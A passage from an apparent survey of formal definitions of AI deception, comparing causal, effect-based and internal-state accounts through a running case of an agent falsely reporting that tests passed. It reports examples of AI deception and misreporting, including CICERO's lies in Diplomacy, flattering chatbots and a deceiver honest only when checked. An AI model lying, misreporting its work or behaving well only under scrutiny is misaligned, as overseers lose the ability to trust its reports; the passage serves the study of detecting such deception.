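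Once every agent has a policy, we can use the model to work out what would have happened if something had been different. We first infer what the hidden randomness could have been, given what did happen, then change the variable of interest and recompute everything that depends on it. Suppose a tells b that the tests passed, and a colleague would have told b the same thing if a hadn't. If we change a's report to silence, the colleague speaks, so b would have believed that the tests passed anyway.

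Even though the colleague stood ready to tell the same lie, a's report still caused b's belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. Their definition of causation lets us hold some variables at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Likewise, if we hold fixed that the colleague doesn't lie, b would not form the belief without a's report.

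The effect of a change also depends on whether the agents learn about it before they choose their policies. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a firm treats a degree as a sign that a worker is diligent. The firm will still do so if someone secretly forces a worker to go to university, but if it knows that a lottery picks the students, it can't infer anything about diligence from the degree.

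### The war game

Ward and colleagues define belief, intention and deception as follows:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knows that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ was false.
- An agent intends to influence a variable if doing so was the reason for its decision, meaning that it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved. It intends the best possible outcome of that variable.
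- A signaller deceives a target about φ if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes φ although φ is false, and the signaller does not believe φ.

Philosophers call acting as though one were certain of something "acceptance", and usually distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues equate the two.

Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller can see which. It either defends its position or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for taking the action its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its total utility is therefore:

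| Signaller | Target attacks | Target does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

In this equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Retreating would therefore prompt an attack, giving a strong signaller 0 instead of 3 and a weak one 1 instead of 2. Both types defend, so the target learns nothing about the signaller's type from seeing a defence. It expects 0.9 from holding off and 0.1 from attacking, so it holds off. Its plan to attack after a retreat doesn't affect its payoff because it never sees one, so neither side can gain by changing its policy.

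Now let φ be "the signaller is strong", and suppose that the signaller is actually weak.

The target believes φ, that the signaller is strong. If it could see the signaller's type, it would attack weak signallers and leave strong ones alone. In the actual game it never attacks, which is how it would act if it knew the signaller was strong. Since the signaller is weak, this belief is false.

The signaller intends the target's decision, because a weak signaller defends only to prevent an attack. If it knew that the target would never attack, it would retreat and get 3 instead of 2.

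The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so learning that φ was false would not change what it does. It therefore fails the second half of the definition of belief and does not believe φ. All three conditions for deception hold, so the weak signaller deceives the target. The signaller gets 2.9 on average by always defending, compared with 2.8 under an honest policy of defending only when strong.

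The last step also has the odd consequence that, by this definition, a strong signaller doesn't believe it is strong. It can see that it is strong, but it defends regardless. A weak signaller likewise doesn't believe it is weak. In van Ditmarsch's terms, both are bluffing, although they know their own strength. The definition therefore cannot distinguish a lie from a bluff in this game, but that distinction isn't necessary because either can deceive.

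### The submarine and the umpire

Two other examples show what the conditions exclude. In the first, one submarine sends another the location of a minefield. The message is honest, but noise corrupts it, and the receiving submarine forms a false belief about where the mines are. The sender wanted to steer the other submarine to safety. It did not intend the decision that the receiver made, so it did not deceive the receiver.

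In the second, a tennis umpire sees whether a ball is in or out with 99% accuracy. The umpire mistakenly sees a ball as in and calls it in, and the player believes the call. The umpire intended the player to believe it, but would have called the ball out if they had known it was out. The umpire therefore believed the call, so this was not deception.

An AI agent that misreads failed tests as passing is like the umpire. It believes its report, because it would have reported a failure if it had known that the tests failed. An agent that never looks at the output, and would report a pass whatever the result, does not believe its report. The counterfactual definition therefore distinguishes these two agents, which Wooldridge's method could not do. An engineer could check the result by running each agent again with an unmistakable failure in the test output.

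### Believing what one merely bets on

The target in the war game starts with a credence of 0.9 that the signaller is strong. After seeing the signaller defend, its credence is 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1), which is still 0.9. The target knows the signaller's policy and has updated correctly. In a Kripke model, it would consider both worlds possible and believe neither, so no one would have deceived it. Ward and colleagues count it as deceived because it has to act, and it acts as it would if it were certain the signaller was strong.

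Whether the target counts as believing φ depends on the payoffs as well as on how likely it thinks φ is. Here any credence above 0.5 is enough, but with other payoffs an agent can "believe" something it considers very unlikely. For example, someone who buys fire insurance acts as they would if they knew their house would burn down, and they would not have bought it if they had known the house was safe. If buying insurance is the only decision in the model, this person counts as believing that the house will burn down.

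Under the definition, people also have no beliefs about facts that don't affect what they do. A user who approves every repair, whatever the tests show, has no belief about the tests, so no report can deceive them about the results. Nor can a chatbot deceive someone who asks a question out of curiosity and never acts on the answer, though most people would say that a chatbot that lied to them had deceived them.

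Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This is reasonable for the war game, where the signaller cares only about whether it is attacked. They acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than using a continuous measure. One based on credence would give a different answer here, because the signaller's defence doesn't change the target's credence. The signaller is at fault for withholding information that would have corrected the target's mistake.

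Another problem is that the second condition only requires the target to have a false belief, although Ward and colleagues explain it as requiring that the target is caused to have one. Suppose b wrongly believes the tests passed, having seen an old result on the test server, and means to approve the repair but hasn't yet. Agent a, which would do the same whatever the tests showed, reminds b of the deadline, and b approves. Agent a intended the approval, b acts as though the tests passed, and a doesn't believe that they did, so the definition counts a's reminder as deceiving b about the tests.

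Adding the missing causal condition would not exclude this case. Without the reminder, b would have withheld approval whatever the tests had shown, and so would have had no belief about them in this sense. The reminder therefore causes the belief. More generally, anything that gets people to act can give them beliefs if belief is defined as a pattern of behaviour.

### What counts as the reason for a choice

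The definition of intention comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who consider an agent that assigns probabilities to causal models and utilities to outcomes. Roughly, the agent intends its action to affect a variable if another action would be at least as good when the variable is guaranteed to take the value the first action would give it.

This simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The test therefore implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of variables that would remove his motive if they were all guaranteed. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

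Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives one considers. A philanthropist can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, for a utility of 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme, which would then give him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so compared with that programme he intended only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intended both, because neither the schools nor the clinics alone would be worth 8. Someone evaluating a false test report must likewise choose whether to compare it with an honest report or with silence.

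Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the rule that an agent intends the best possible outcome of a variable it influences. Their example is a recommender system that shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the system prefers but can't influence. Under the old rule, the system intends only this outcome, and not that the user stays awake and watches. The 2023 definition of deception uses the same rule. If a storm occasionally forced the target in the war game to withdraw, and the signaller preferred this to just not being attacked, the signaller would intend only the withdrawal. Under that definition, it would not be deceiving a target that merely held off attacking.

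The 2024 definition asks in which settings an outcome was a reason. An agent following policy π intentionally causes certain outcomes if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with those outcomes guaranteed in those settings]

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would do. Here E_π[U] is the agent's expected utility under π.

This definition gives a sensible result in the war game when the target's policy is held fixed. Always defending is worth 2.9 to the signaller. An honest policy would be worth 3 if the target were guaranteed not to attack weak signallers, so that guarantee would remove the reason for always defending. Guaranteeing that the target won't attack strong signallers adds nothing. The signaller therefore intentionally prevents an attack when it is weak, but not when it is strong, because a strong signaller would have defended anyway.

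The game has another equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only if it sees a defence. In this equilibrium the result is reversed, and only the strong signaller acts in order to prevent an attack. The weak signaller would retreat anyway, so it does not deceive the target, even though the target is as wrong about it as before. Whether a signaller deceives therefore depends on the agents' whole policies as well as on the rules of the game.

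Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, so the graph alone can sometimes rule out intent. If b's approval has no direct or indirect effect on a's utility, a cannot intend the approval, and so cannot deceive b under the 2023 definition. But engineers rarely have such a graph for a trained model, because they know what they rewarded in training and not necessarily what the model learned to pursue.

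### Deceivers that don't know the truth

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) had earlier defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. The definition mainly requires that the signaller's choice affects the target's decision by affecting what the target can learn about some fact, and that the target would act differently if it could see the fact directly. This covers an AI that guards a diamond and is rewarded for precise predictions. The AI reports the diamond's position in coordinates that no human can follow, so its overseer can only guess whether the diamond is still there. The later definition excludes this case because the guess does not affect the AI's utility.

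In another of their examples, an AI can withhold an intelligence report from a military commander. The report reveals whether a nuclear attack is coming, but the AI hasn't read it. The AI only wants to prevent a launch, while the commander wants to launch if and only if an attack is coming. If an attack is unlikely, the commander will not launch without the report, so the AI withholds it. Ward and colleagues suggested that a definition based on honesty would exclude this case, because the AI does not observe what it is hiding.

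The 2023 definition doesn't exclude this case. Suppose an attack is coming. The commander acts as though none is, and would have launched had they known. The AI intends the commander's decision not to launch, because revealing the report would be just as good if the commander were certain not to launch. The AI does not believe that no attack is coming, because it withholds the report whatever the report contains. Calling this deception is defensible, since Sakama also allows deception by an agent that believes neither a statement nor its negation. But the AI and the commander may think an attack equally unlikely, yet the definition counts only the commander as believing that none is coming.

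The war game gives a less stable answer if the signaller can't see its own type. The same policies are still a Nash equilibrium, although the target's threat is no longer credible, because a retreat would reveal nothing about the signaller's strength. The signaller gets 2.9 on average by defending and would get 0.1 by retreating. It doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend even if it learned that it was weak. The target does believe that the signaller is strong, although both have the same credence of 0.9.

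Whether this signaller deceives the target depends on its intention. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the signaller would get 2.9 by defending and 2.1 by retreating, so it would still defend. So it does not defend in order to prevent an attack, and it is not deceiving the target.

However, this assumes that the model has a single variable for the signaller's utility. Suppose it instead has one variable for the 2 points and another for the 1 point. The signaller then resembles Louis, because it has two sufficient reasons to defend: it wants to avoid an attack, and defending is probably the action it prefers. Retreating would be as good as defending if both the target's decision and the 1-point payoff were guaranteed, but not if only one were. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the signaller now intends to influence the target's decision and becomes a deceiver, even though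 its situation and behaviour haven't changed.

### Testing the intentions of learned agents

The 2024 paper also gives a behavioural version of its definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. An evaluator guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the utility-based one if the agent does as well as possible under every intervention and changes its policy only when doing so makes it strictly better off.

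They apply the test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped going to the end when a coin was put in front of it, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

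They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

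A third test went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. That may be true, but the added sentence may instead have led GPT-4 to recognise what the text was about, or to give more weight to avoiding harm. In CoinRun, moving the coin guarantees the outcome, but with a language model the intervention is a sentence in the prompt, which can change how the model interprets its task as well as what it has left to achieve.

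These demonstrations use a handful of prompts, and none tests for deception. A comparable test for agent a would tell it that b has already approved the repair and check whether it still reports a pass. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes related experiments on two families of language models, using guessing games and stock trading. In some experiments, behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism it seemed to indicate. Others showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

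### What behaviour leaves open

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how this can happen even with unlimited observations. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how each affects patients' blood pressure and health. Two causal models fit everything anyone has observed but disagree about patients whose blood pressure another drug keeps high. In one model, the first treatment helps 20% of these patients and the second helps 80%. In the other, the first helps 80% and the second 40%. The AI would choose differently depending on which model it had learned, and no one can tell which from its past choices.

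Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the advantage that the AI attributes to the second treatment must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without any data. That range doesn't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the data does rule one out. The data is more likely to do so if the new situation resembles ones that were common in it.

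If deception is defined by counterfactual behaviour, whether an agent believes that the tests passed depends on what it would have reported had it known that they failed. A serious limitation is that a log of its reports may contain no such case. An evaluator can create one, however, which is an advantage over definitions that treat belief as a primitive. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this approach more promising. If an agent performs well under a wide enough range of interventions, one can recover its causal model of the world from its behaviour. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent is not competent enough, a different model can explain the same behaviour equally well.

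The theorem also requires knowing the agent's utility. The behavioural test for intention does not, but it assumes that the evaluator and the agent share the same causal model. So inferring what the agent believes requires knowing what it wants, and vice versa.

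## Definitions used in AI research: by effect and by internal state

Many AI researchers define deception by the false beliefs a system produces and whom they benefit, so that they don't have to infer the system's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions the simplest version, detecting false statements regardless of what the model believes. Honest mistakes are also false statements, so most effect-based definitions add a condition to exclude them.

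### False beliefs that serve another end

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Its main example is CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game *Diplomacy*, in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to defend it there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. In another game, CICERO explained a ten-minute outage by telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

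"Systematically" excludes isolated mistakes. "Some outcome other than the truth" covers winning games, pleasing users and imitating text, so the definition is very broad. A language model that repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis counts as deceptive, because it learned to imitate people who say so.

Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that AI systems have beliefs and goals, but they don't want their definition to depend on those arguments. Some critics say that a language model only plays roles, but Park and colleagues reply that the roles can be deceptive and do harm. Others call language models "stochastic parrots" that predict words without understanding them, but some of those words still give people true beliefs and others give them false ones. Park and colleagues argue that what matters for managing risk is whether the behaviour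 would count as deceptive in a human.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* accepts the definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a system misleads people. Its example is a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two tosses are independent.

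The paper suggests comparing two kinds of falsehood: denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which has no such benefit. A system that favours only the first kind is responding to the advantage. For agent a, an evaluator could compare how often it reports failed tests as passes with how often it reports passes as failures. If a misreads the output at random, both errors should appear.

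### Definitions borrowed from animal signalling

Biologists also study deception without knowing what the deceiver thinks. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, adapt their approach. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a belief and act on it, and three conditions hold:

- The action benefits the signaller, or could benefit it.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
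- The receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own belief, whether or not it is false.

The definition avoids intention, but its last condition still refers to the signaller's beliefs. This gives the right result for the agent that misread the test output, because b ends up agreeing with a, but an evaluator has to know what a believes to reach that result. Under this condition, as under the formula by Sakama and colleagues, Sartre's prisoner counts as deceiving the guards about his comrade, although Chen and colleagues elsewhere describe deception as inducing false beliefs.

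Their method for separating deception from hallucination is easier to apply. A model that invents a reference because it doesn't know a real one has made an error, even if the reference impresses the user. They call a behaviour deception if it meets three observable criteria: it becomes more likely as the reward for it increases, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what people believe and do. The distinction matters because better data and calibration should reduce hallucination, while deception calls for adversarial testing and oversight.

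It is less clear what "benefits the signaller" means for a program. Kenton and colleagues, who proposed a similar definition in 2021, suggested using either the training objective or one inferred from the system's behaviour in new situations. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, objects that the training objective is too narrow, and that inferring an objective is nearly as difficult as attributing preferences to AI systems. This is a serious problem for any definition that drops intention but keeps benefit, because user b's approval benefits signaller a only if a pursues approval.

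In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) also refers to goals but asks which systems are capable of deception. To qualify, a system must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Qualifying systems then differ in how skilfully they deceive, how much they learn, how inclined they are to deceive, how explicit their internal representations are, and how much they know about their situation. These five dimensions distinguish a poker program from a scheming assistant, and Dung argues that experiments can measure all of them.

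### What the hearer would believe after looking into it

Tarsney also drops the benefit requirement. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and sometimes no human has the relevant intention. A political campaign might use a language model to write thousands of personal messages without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. A system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

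Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. She doesn't have to reason well. Tarsney keeps the conditions this modest so that researchers can approximate them with real people.

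For example, suppose b gives a probability of 0.5 that a repair works, and would endorse 0.7 after studying the evidence. A statement that lowers b's probability to 0.3 is deceptive. Overselling something that is probably true can also be deceptive. A statement that raises b's probability to 0.95 is deceptive because it leaves b 0.25 away from 0.7 instead of 0.2.

The standard is the hearer's own considered view instead of the truth because Tarsney is worried about paternalism. If the aim were only to give people justified beliefs, a system could hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people correctly concluded that vaccines are generally safe. Someone, probably a developer or a regulator, would also have to decide which beliefs are justified.

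The account also defines manipulation as moving someone's choices away from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Unlike Leturc and Bonnet's definition, this one doesn't require concealment, so ordinary advertising can count as manipulation.

The definition covers palters, which are true but misleading statements, without a special clause. If b can open the test log, "Every test I ran passed" moves b away from what b would believe after reading the log. But the definition works badly when only the speaker has the evidence. Suppose a ran the tests and kept no log. Whether the tests passed or failed, b could learn the same things from other sources and would react the same way to a's report that they passed. The definition therefore gives the same verdict whether the report is honest or a lie.

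Measuring deception in this sense would require comparing people's beliefs before they read a system's output, after they read it, and after they have studied the question properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can cheaply produce many variants. Tarsney therefore proposes training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and supply the missing context.

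### Measuring what the listener loses

Decision theory offers a measure of deception that a computer can calculate. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which agents act step by step without seeing the full state of the world. In the paper's example, Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about some of its features before Luca decides whether to view it.

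They measure deception by the listener's regret:

Regret = (listener's expected reward when acting on its earlier beliefs) − (listener's expected reward when acting on its beliefs after listening)

A speaker with positive regret is deceptive, because the listener would have done better not to listen. Negative regret makes the speaker altruistic.

Suppose b gains 1 by approving a working repair, loses 4 by approving a broken one, and gets 0 otherwise. If b thinks the two are equally likely, approving has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so b declines and gets 0. If a falsely reports that the repair works, b approves it and loses 4. The regret is 0 − (−4) = 4.

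However, the regret is also 4 if the tests passed despite the fault and a reported this honestly. If b was going to approve the repair anyway, lying causes no regret.

Rewarding the listener for accurate beliefs can fix the second problem, because a lie then causes regret even when it changes no decision. In a study where 50 people rated conversations for deceptiveness, this version matched their ratings better than one based on the outcome of the task. For the house sale, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.34. A weighted combination reached 0.70 there, but only 0.37 in conversations between a nutritionist and a patient. The researchers chose the weights by regression, which gave the combination an advantage over the simpler measures.

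Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, developed the belief version into a metric called belief misalignment. It divides the state of the world into features that are either true (1) or false (0), and compares the listener's beliefs with them before and after the conversation:

Belief misalignment = (‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁) / n

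Here φ is the list of true values, b_start and b_end are the probabilities the listener gives each feature, n is the number of things the speaker said, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer starts at 0.5 for "large" and 0.5 for "garage", so the total error is 1. If two remarks by the seller raise both probabilities to 0.9, the error becomes 1.8 and the score is (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. A seller who corrects the buyer's mistakes gets a negative raw score, but the published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

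In the experiments, one language model played the speaker and another a listener with no reason to suspect deception. A further model estimated what the listener believed after each remark. The four tasks were selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, and belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings:

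| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much less accurate the listener's beliefs become | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Remarks that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Remarks that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judge model's score from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

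The second row is a reason for caution. This version of regret counts every change of belief, including changes towards the truth, so it doesn't distinguish lying from teaching. It still did almost as well as belief misalignment, and with 60 dialogues the difference could easily be chance.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceive in 26% of dialogue turns by default, and that models trained with human feedback deceive at a rate of 43%. These figures aren't comparable. The 26% matches the average deception count across the four tasks, while the 43% matches the average belief misalignment, which measures how far beliefs moved, not a share of turns. The eight models they tested are also more than two years old.

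Training on human feedback had mixed effects. In the house sale, the largest Llama model scored 0.20 before such training and 0.67 after it, but in nutrition advice its score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model with belief misalignment as a penalty. It scored 0.11 on the house sale, 77.6% below the standard version's 0.49, while its task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The metric can therefore be used for training, which would be hard with a definition that requires identifying the model's intentions. The result doesn't show that the model became less likely to deceive people who are more suspicious than the simulated listener.

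### Signals that everyone discounts

Real users learn, so if b knows that agents often report passes falsely, b will trust the reports less, and it is unclear whether a false report still deceives. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a blog post, examines this question using signalling games, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver responds. A signal's meaning is just its effect on the receiver's probabilities. The post first defines a signal as deceptive if it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state and benefits the sender. The sender doesn't need a mind, because "benefit" only means that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent.

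In the post's example, a firefly enters a new part of the forest, which may contain a mate, a predator or nothing. Mates flash to attract each other, and some predators have evolved to copy the flash.

| The firefly's beliefs | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, if it assumes only mates flash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, if it knows predators flash too | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

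At first the fireflies assume that only mates flash. A predator's flash lowers the probability they assign to a predator from 1/6 to 0 and brings the predator a meal, so it is deceptive. After the fireflies adapt over many generations, the same flash raises that probability from 1/6 to 1/3. This moves their belief closer to the truth, so the flash is no longer deceptive by this definition.

The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this conclusion. They agree that the flash seems deceptive but hold that it isn't, because not all sneaky behaviour is deception.

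The post's preferred account comes from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who separate what a signal means from the information it carries. A signal gets its meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates want to find each other, so the flash means "mate here", and a predator's flash is false however well the fireflies have adapted to it. Likewise, "The tests passed" gets its meaning from all the exchanges where both sides want an accurate report. The account also implies that nobody can lie in a language that only enemies have ever used with each other, because its signals would have no meaning.

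A commenter on the post points out that the definition uses only one probability. The predator's flash also raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, which is why the firefly approaches. In the commenter's own example, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses give the correct direction, and the rest give the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker allows for hostile witnesses, so the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability of south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks south.

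The two measures by Abdulhai and colleagues give opposite results for this witness. If each direction counts as a feature, the total error in the seeker's beliefs falls from 1.5 to about 1.33, so belief misalignment is negative. Task-based regret is positive, because the seeker would have done better by picking a direction at random. Belief misalignment gives the more intuitive result only if the listener is naive, as in the experiments.

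For test reports, discounting may not help the liar's defence. Suppose that half of all repairs pass, that agents always report a pass correctly, and that they report one failure in five as a pass. If b knows all this, a reported pass raises b's probability of a real pass from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. If the tests failed, the report has moved b's belief away from the truth, so it is deceptive even by the definition under which the adapted predator's flash was not. The flash was not deceptive under that definition because it also ruled out "nothing". Kripke models do not represent this change in probability, because b never rules out a failure.

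But the lie no longer counts as deceptive if we divide "failed" into "failed and a reports it honestly" and "failed and a lies", because the probability of the second, the true state, rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. A definition based on probabilities therefore needs a fixed question, as Tarsney's has. The natural question here is whether the tests passed.

### Generalized beliefs and desires

Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that behavioural definitions count too many errors as deception. Suppose, for example, that a woman whose phone shows the wrong date tells a friend that they are late for their Tuesday seminar. It is Monday, and he laughs at her, but he believes her when she shows him the phone. Although she has simply made a mistake, her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition because it has moved him away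 from what he would believe with all the information. His false belief also spares her more mockery, which serves her goals as Dung's definition requires.

The same can happen with a language model that learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't one. If the model represents this claim as true and links to a forum post to satisfy a doubtful user, it still meets both definitions.

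Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and Dung was defining a minimal capacity, so neither example refutes them. Tarsney may want to count errors as deception, since the aim is a stricter standard for AI than for people. The examples are a better argument against using either account to decide whether a system is deceiving strategically.

That decision seems to require beliefs and desires, so Thormann defines weaker versions, called g-beliefs and g-desires, that even simple machines can have. A system's states count as a g-belief that p and a g-desire that q if they meet two conditions:

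- Together they function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
- They can be recombined. Replacing p or q with a sufficiently different proposition makes the system behave differently.

"Function" means that the states exist because a designer gave them this role or because that role proved useful in training. These states can malfunction, so a system can have false g-beliefs.

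A thermostat qualifies because it turns the heating on when it measures 17 degrees and its target is 20, but turns it off if the measurement changes to 22 or the target changes to 15. A table doesn't qualify. Its four legs have the function of keeping it stable so that people can sit at it, but it can't remove a leg when its owner wants people to stay away. An animal's warning call doesn't qualify either if it always makes others flee, because it combines information and instruction in a single state.

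An entity E then strategically deceives an agent A if:

- E's behaviour causes A to g-believe something false, p, or stops A from g-believing that p is false.
- E g-believes that p is false.
- E g-desires that A g-believe p, g-believes that its behaviour will achieve this, and behaves as it does because of these two states.

Under this definition, a thermostat can't deceive anyone, because it has no states about what others believe. The agent that misread the test output doesn't deceive b either, because it g-believes its own report. The definition also excludes an agent that never looked at the results and reports a pass because it wants b to believe the tests passed, since it has no g-belief that they failed. This is a gap if the definition is meant to cover the most dangerous cases, because an agent that wants approval and doesn't care whether its code works could do a lot of damage by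 bluffing.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, likewise says that a deceiver must privately represent the truth accurately while misleading someone. It advises researchers to be careful with mentalistic terms when their experiments can't establish both conditions.

### Which kind of definition to use

The argument about error is too strong if it applies to every behavioural approach. Chen and colleagues' three marks would distinguish the seahorse case from deception if the model makes the false claim just as often when it brings no benefit. The marks are less good at distinguishing learned reflexes from deception. A chatbot may flatter users because disagreement lowered its ratings in training, without representing what anyone believes. Its flattery can still have all three marks, since it can be more frequent when it brings a benefit, recur reliably and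 mislead people. Thormann would call the flattery strategic only if the chatbot adjusts it to what each user is disposed to believe.

Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever its internal states, but argues that g-attitudes make the danger easier to predict. A system that tracks what its listeners believe can adapt its lies to new people and situations, while one that relies on reflexes can't. This argument is convincing for an AI trying to escape control, but less so for a flattering chatbot with millions of users, which could do widespread harm without adapting to any of them.

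Behaviour may also stop being good evidence. A skilled deceiver could be honest whenever someone might check, so its record would look like that of an honest system. This makes deception harder to detect, but it doesn't show that effect-based definitions are wrong. If *a* lies only about results that *b* will never look up, *b* still ends up with false beliefs, and the lie is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. A definition based on internal states helps with detection only if someone can find those states. Researchers have trained probes that pick out candidates for g-beliefs in language models, but Thormann grants that nobody has yet shown that these candidates combine with g-desires in the way strategic deception requires.

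Someone deciding whether to rely on a's reports needs to know their effect, which an evaluator can estimate by comparing the reports with the logs. An engineer who finds that a reports failures as passes also needs to know why. A better parser will fix the problem if a misreads the output, but not if a wants b to believe the report, because a will then only be able to detect more reliably when to lie.

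## Where the definitions give different verdicts on the same cases

Whether a false test report counts as deception depends on which definition an evaluator picks. To compare the definitions, it helps to start from a case they agree on and change as little as possible. In the plain lie, agent a has seen the tests fail. It tells user b that they passed, so that b will believe this and approve the repair, and b does both. The variations are:

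- Honest error: a misreads the output and sincerely reports a pass.
- Fluent guess: a never ran the tests and has no belief about them, but writes a convincing report of a pass. In fact they fail.
- Disbelieved statement: b has the log open and doesn't believe the report.
- Accidental truth: a wrongly thinks that the tests failed and reports a pass to mislead b, but they did pass.
- Misleading truth: a runs only the tests it expects to pass and says "Every test I ran passed", so that b will think the whole suite passed.
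- Silence: b saw an old pass on the test server. Agent a knows that the tests failed and says nothing, so that b will approve.
- Trained reflex: a has registered the failure, but training rewarded cheerful reports, and it now ends every job with "The tests passed". It has no aim concerning what b believes.
- Role-play: b asks a to play a dishonest contractor reporting on this repair. Agent a knows that the tests failed and says in character that they passed.

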